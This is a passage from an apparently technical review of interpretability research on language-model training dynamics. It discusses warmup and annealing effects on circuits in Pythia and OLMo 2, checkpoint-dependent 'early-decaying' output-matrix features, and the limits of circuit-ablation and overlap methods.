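New seeds do not change the training schedule, so a dip caused by the schedule would appear with every seed. Pythia's learning rate warms up until step 1,430 and then declines, and the warmup ends during the period when accuracy on the name task is lowest. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' internal representations also changed fastest around this time.

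He and colleagues tested whether the warmup sets the timing of early changes by training small models with 31 million parameters on Pythia's data. Halving the warmup did not move the step at which the typical feature of the output matrix peaked, but changing only the output matrix's learning rate did. The peak came at step 128 with a quarter of the usual rate, step 64 with the usual rate and step 32 with four times the rate. Each condition had only one run, and each checkpoint in this range came at twice the step of the one before, so the test could have missed a smaller effect of the warmup. A similar experiment on the name task would show whether the dip moves with the schedule.

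Annealing changes much more at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tracks the circuit for the name task in OLMo 2 1B at eight checkpoints from the main stage and two after annealing. At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much each of the model's 272 attention heads and MLPs contributed to each prompt. They took the top 30% for each prompt and kept the components that were in this group on at least 95% of prompts. They then set the outputs of these components to zero and compared the damage with that from a random set of the same size and composition:

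necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy.

The circuit's necessity was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, then 9% to 13% after annealing. Another solution might have displaced the one in the circuit, but there are several other possible reasons for the drop.

Annealing lowered the learning rate and introduced about 51 billion tokens of curated text at the same time, so either change could explain the result. Both annealed models continued from the same main stage of pretraining, so they are not independent replications.

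Necessity can also fall because removing the random set does more damage. Suppose the original accuracy is 90% and removing the circuit always reduces it to 25%. If removing the random set leaves 80%, necessity is 61%. If it leaves 35%, necessity is 11%, even though the model depends on the circuit as much as before. This is a realistic concern in a model this small. On a multiple-choice task about colours, removing a random set after annealing reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 38–63%, and removing the circuit reduced it to 28–30%.

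The researchers selected the circuit's components anew at each checkpoint, so the circuit differed each time. When they used only the top 10% of components for each prompt, the shared set covered 19–26% of a prompt's components during most of the main stage and 7% after annealing. The model may have come to use more varied components for different prompts, in which case removing the few shared ones would do less harm. That would be a real change in the model, but not necessarily a new solution.

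If the learning rate falls and the data changes at the same time, either could alter how the model does a task. To separate the two effects, researchers could train two branches from the end of the main stage, one with the old data and a lower learning rate, and the other with the new data and the old learning rate. They should identify the circuit at the end of the main stage and remove those same components in both branches. A branch shows displacement only if it depends less on the old components and more on new ones that do the task differently.

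### Checkpoint choice and the output matrix

A suite with few early checkpoints can miss a short phase, so the entity-comparison study retrained OLMo 2 1B for its first 1,000 steps. The choice of checkpoints can also create an apparent rise and fall, as He and colleagues' work on Pythia's output matrix shows.

This matrix has one row for each token, and a token's logit depends on how well its row matches the model's final vector. He and colleagues approximated every row at 32 checkpoints as a combination of a few features, which are directions from a shared set. Each feature keeps its identity throughout training, but its direction and strength can change. They called a feature early-decaying if it peaked by step 128 and, relative to that peak, was strong within the first 32 steps and much weaker late in training.

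In the main analysis of Pythia 1B, 24.1% of features decayed early. This resembles displacement, in which some parts of the output matrix would rise early and fade as others replaced them. But when the researchers fitted a new set of features using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, almost none decayed early.

| Analysis | Early-decaying features |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, fitted from step 0 | 24.1% |
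| The same features, viewed only from step 256 | 25.4% |
| Pythia 1B, fitted from step 256 | 0.02% |
| Pythia 160M, weakest sparsity penalty | about 46% |
| Pythia 160M, strongest sparsity penalty | 6.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0% |

The second row rules out the explanation that the late-start analysis merely missed the early peaks. If it had, the original features should also have stopped looking early-decaying when the researchers ignored everything before step 256, but they didn't. Without checkpoints near initialization, the fitting method found different features in the same model.

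Some features may decay early because the output matrix begins as random numbers. A method that has to reproduce those numbers needs features for them, and these features will weaken as training overwrites the starting values. He et al. suggest instead that the early-decaying features may reflect the phase in which models predict from word frequency. But Pythia 1B's predictions were closest to word frequencies at step 128, so a fit that starts at step 256 should still show many such features declining. In that fit, 91% of features were strongest at the first checkpoint, yet they never fell below half of that strength.

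The other rows show that the share also depends on the sparsity penalty, which controls how many features the method uses for each row. Repeating a fit with another random seed changed the shares by only about one percentage point, so a result can be reproducible across seeds and still depend on the settings. The matrix's reorganization between steps 512 and about 1,600 was more robust, since 20 of 21 fits to Pythia models identified that window. Any study that finds early-decaying components this way should repeat the fit without the earliest checkpoints and with different settings.

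Changes in the output matrix during training can also distort ordinary scores. Using Pythia 1B, He and colleagues scored the final vectors from step 1,000 with the output matrix from the end of training. Accuracy on simple agreement rose from 80.0% to 92.5%, so the vectors seemed to contain information that the step-1,000 matrix did not yet use. However, accuracy fell to 56.6% when the researchers rotated the later matrix to match the earlier one as closely as possible, so the source of the gain is unclear.

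An immature output matrix is unlikely to explain the whole dip in the name task. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the mature suppressing head into the early models, they left the output matrix unchanged, and accuracy still rose to between 69% and 89%. The early matrix could therefore produce the right answer once the transplanted head supplied the missing correction.

### What causal interventions add

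The main advantage of causal interventions, as that transplant shows, is that they separate the effect of one component from everything else that changes between two checkpoints. They can also help distinguish displacement from counteraction.

An intervention can identify components that matter without showing that they are specific to the task. In its main experiments, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks in five finished models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers used two automated methods to select the important components for each task, then removed each task's circuit in turn and measured the damage.

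| Units in the circuit | Extra damage from a task's own circuit, first method | Extra damage, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

When circuits were made of whole components, removing another task's circuit hurt performance nearly as much as removing the tested task's own circuit, largely because the circuits shared many MLPs. Replacing outputs with their averages instead of zero gave a similar result. So if removing an early circuit damages a late checkpoint, the circuit may simply contain components the model needs for every task. Testing the checkpoint on an unrelated task after the same removal would show whether this is the case.

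Circuits of individual neurons were more specific but less consistent. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one prompt were shared by at least half of the prompts. On the name task, removing the shared neurons did not reduce accuracy. A study that follows a fixed set of neurons through training could therefore miss most of the mechanism.

The method used to find a circuit also affects which components it includes. The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.56. Researchers who compare circuits across checkpoints should therefore use one method throughout. Even then, a low overlap is not enough to show that the model has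 changed its solution.

Intervening on a saved checkpoint cannot show why training changed the model. Suppose removing the fast solution affects the model's behavior early in training but not late, and the reverse is true of the slow solution. The slow solution may have displaced the fast one, or unrelated training may have destroyed the fast one and the slow one then took over its role. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to intervene during training. They could resume from a checkpoint where only the fast solution exists, prevent the slow one from developing, and see whether the fast one survives longer than it does when training continues normally.

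Blocking the slow solution has side effects, because every other component adapts to the change. When He and colleagues altered only the learning rate of the output matrix, the vectors that reach it changed too. Blocking the slow solution could also preserve the fast one by impairing learning in general. A further branch should therefore block an unrelated component, chosen so that blocking it raises the overall loss by a similar amount. If the fast solution fades at the usual time in that branch but persists when the slow solution is blocked, a general impairment of learning can't explain the difference.
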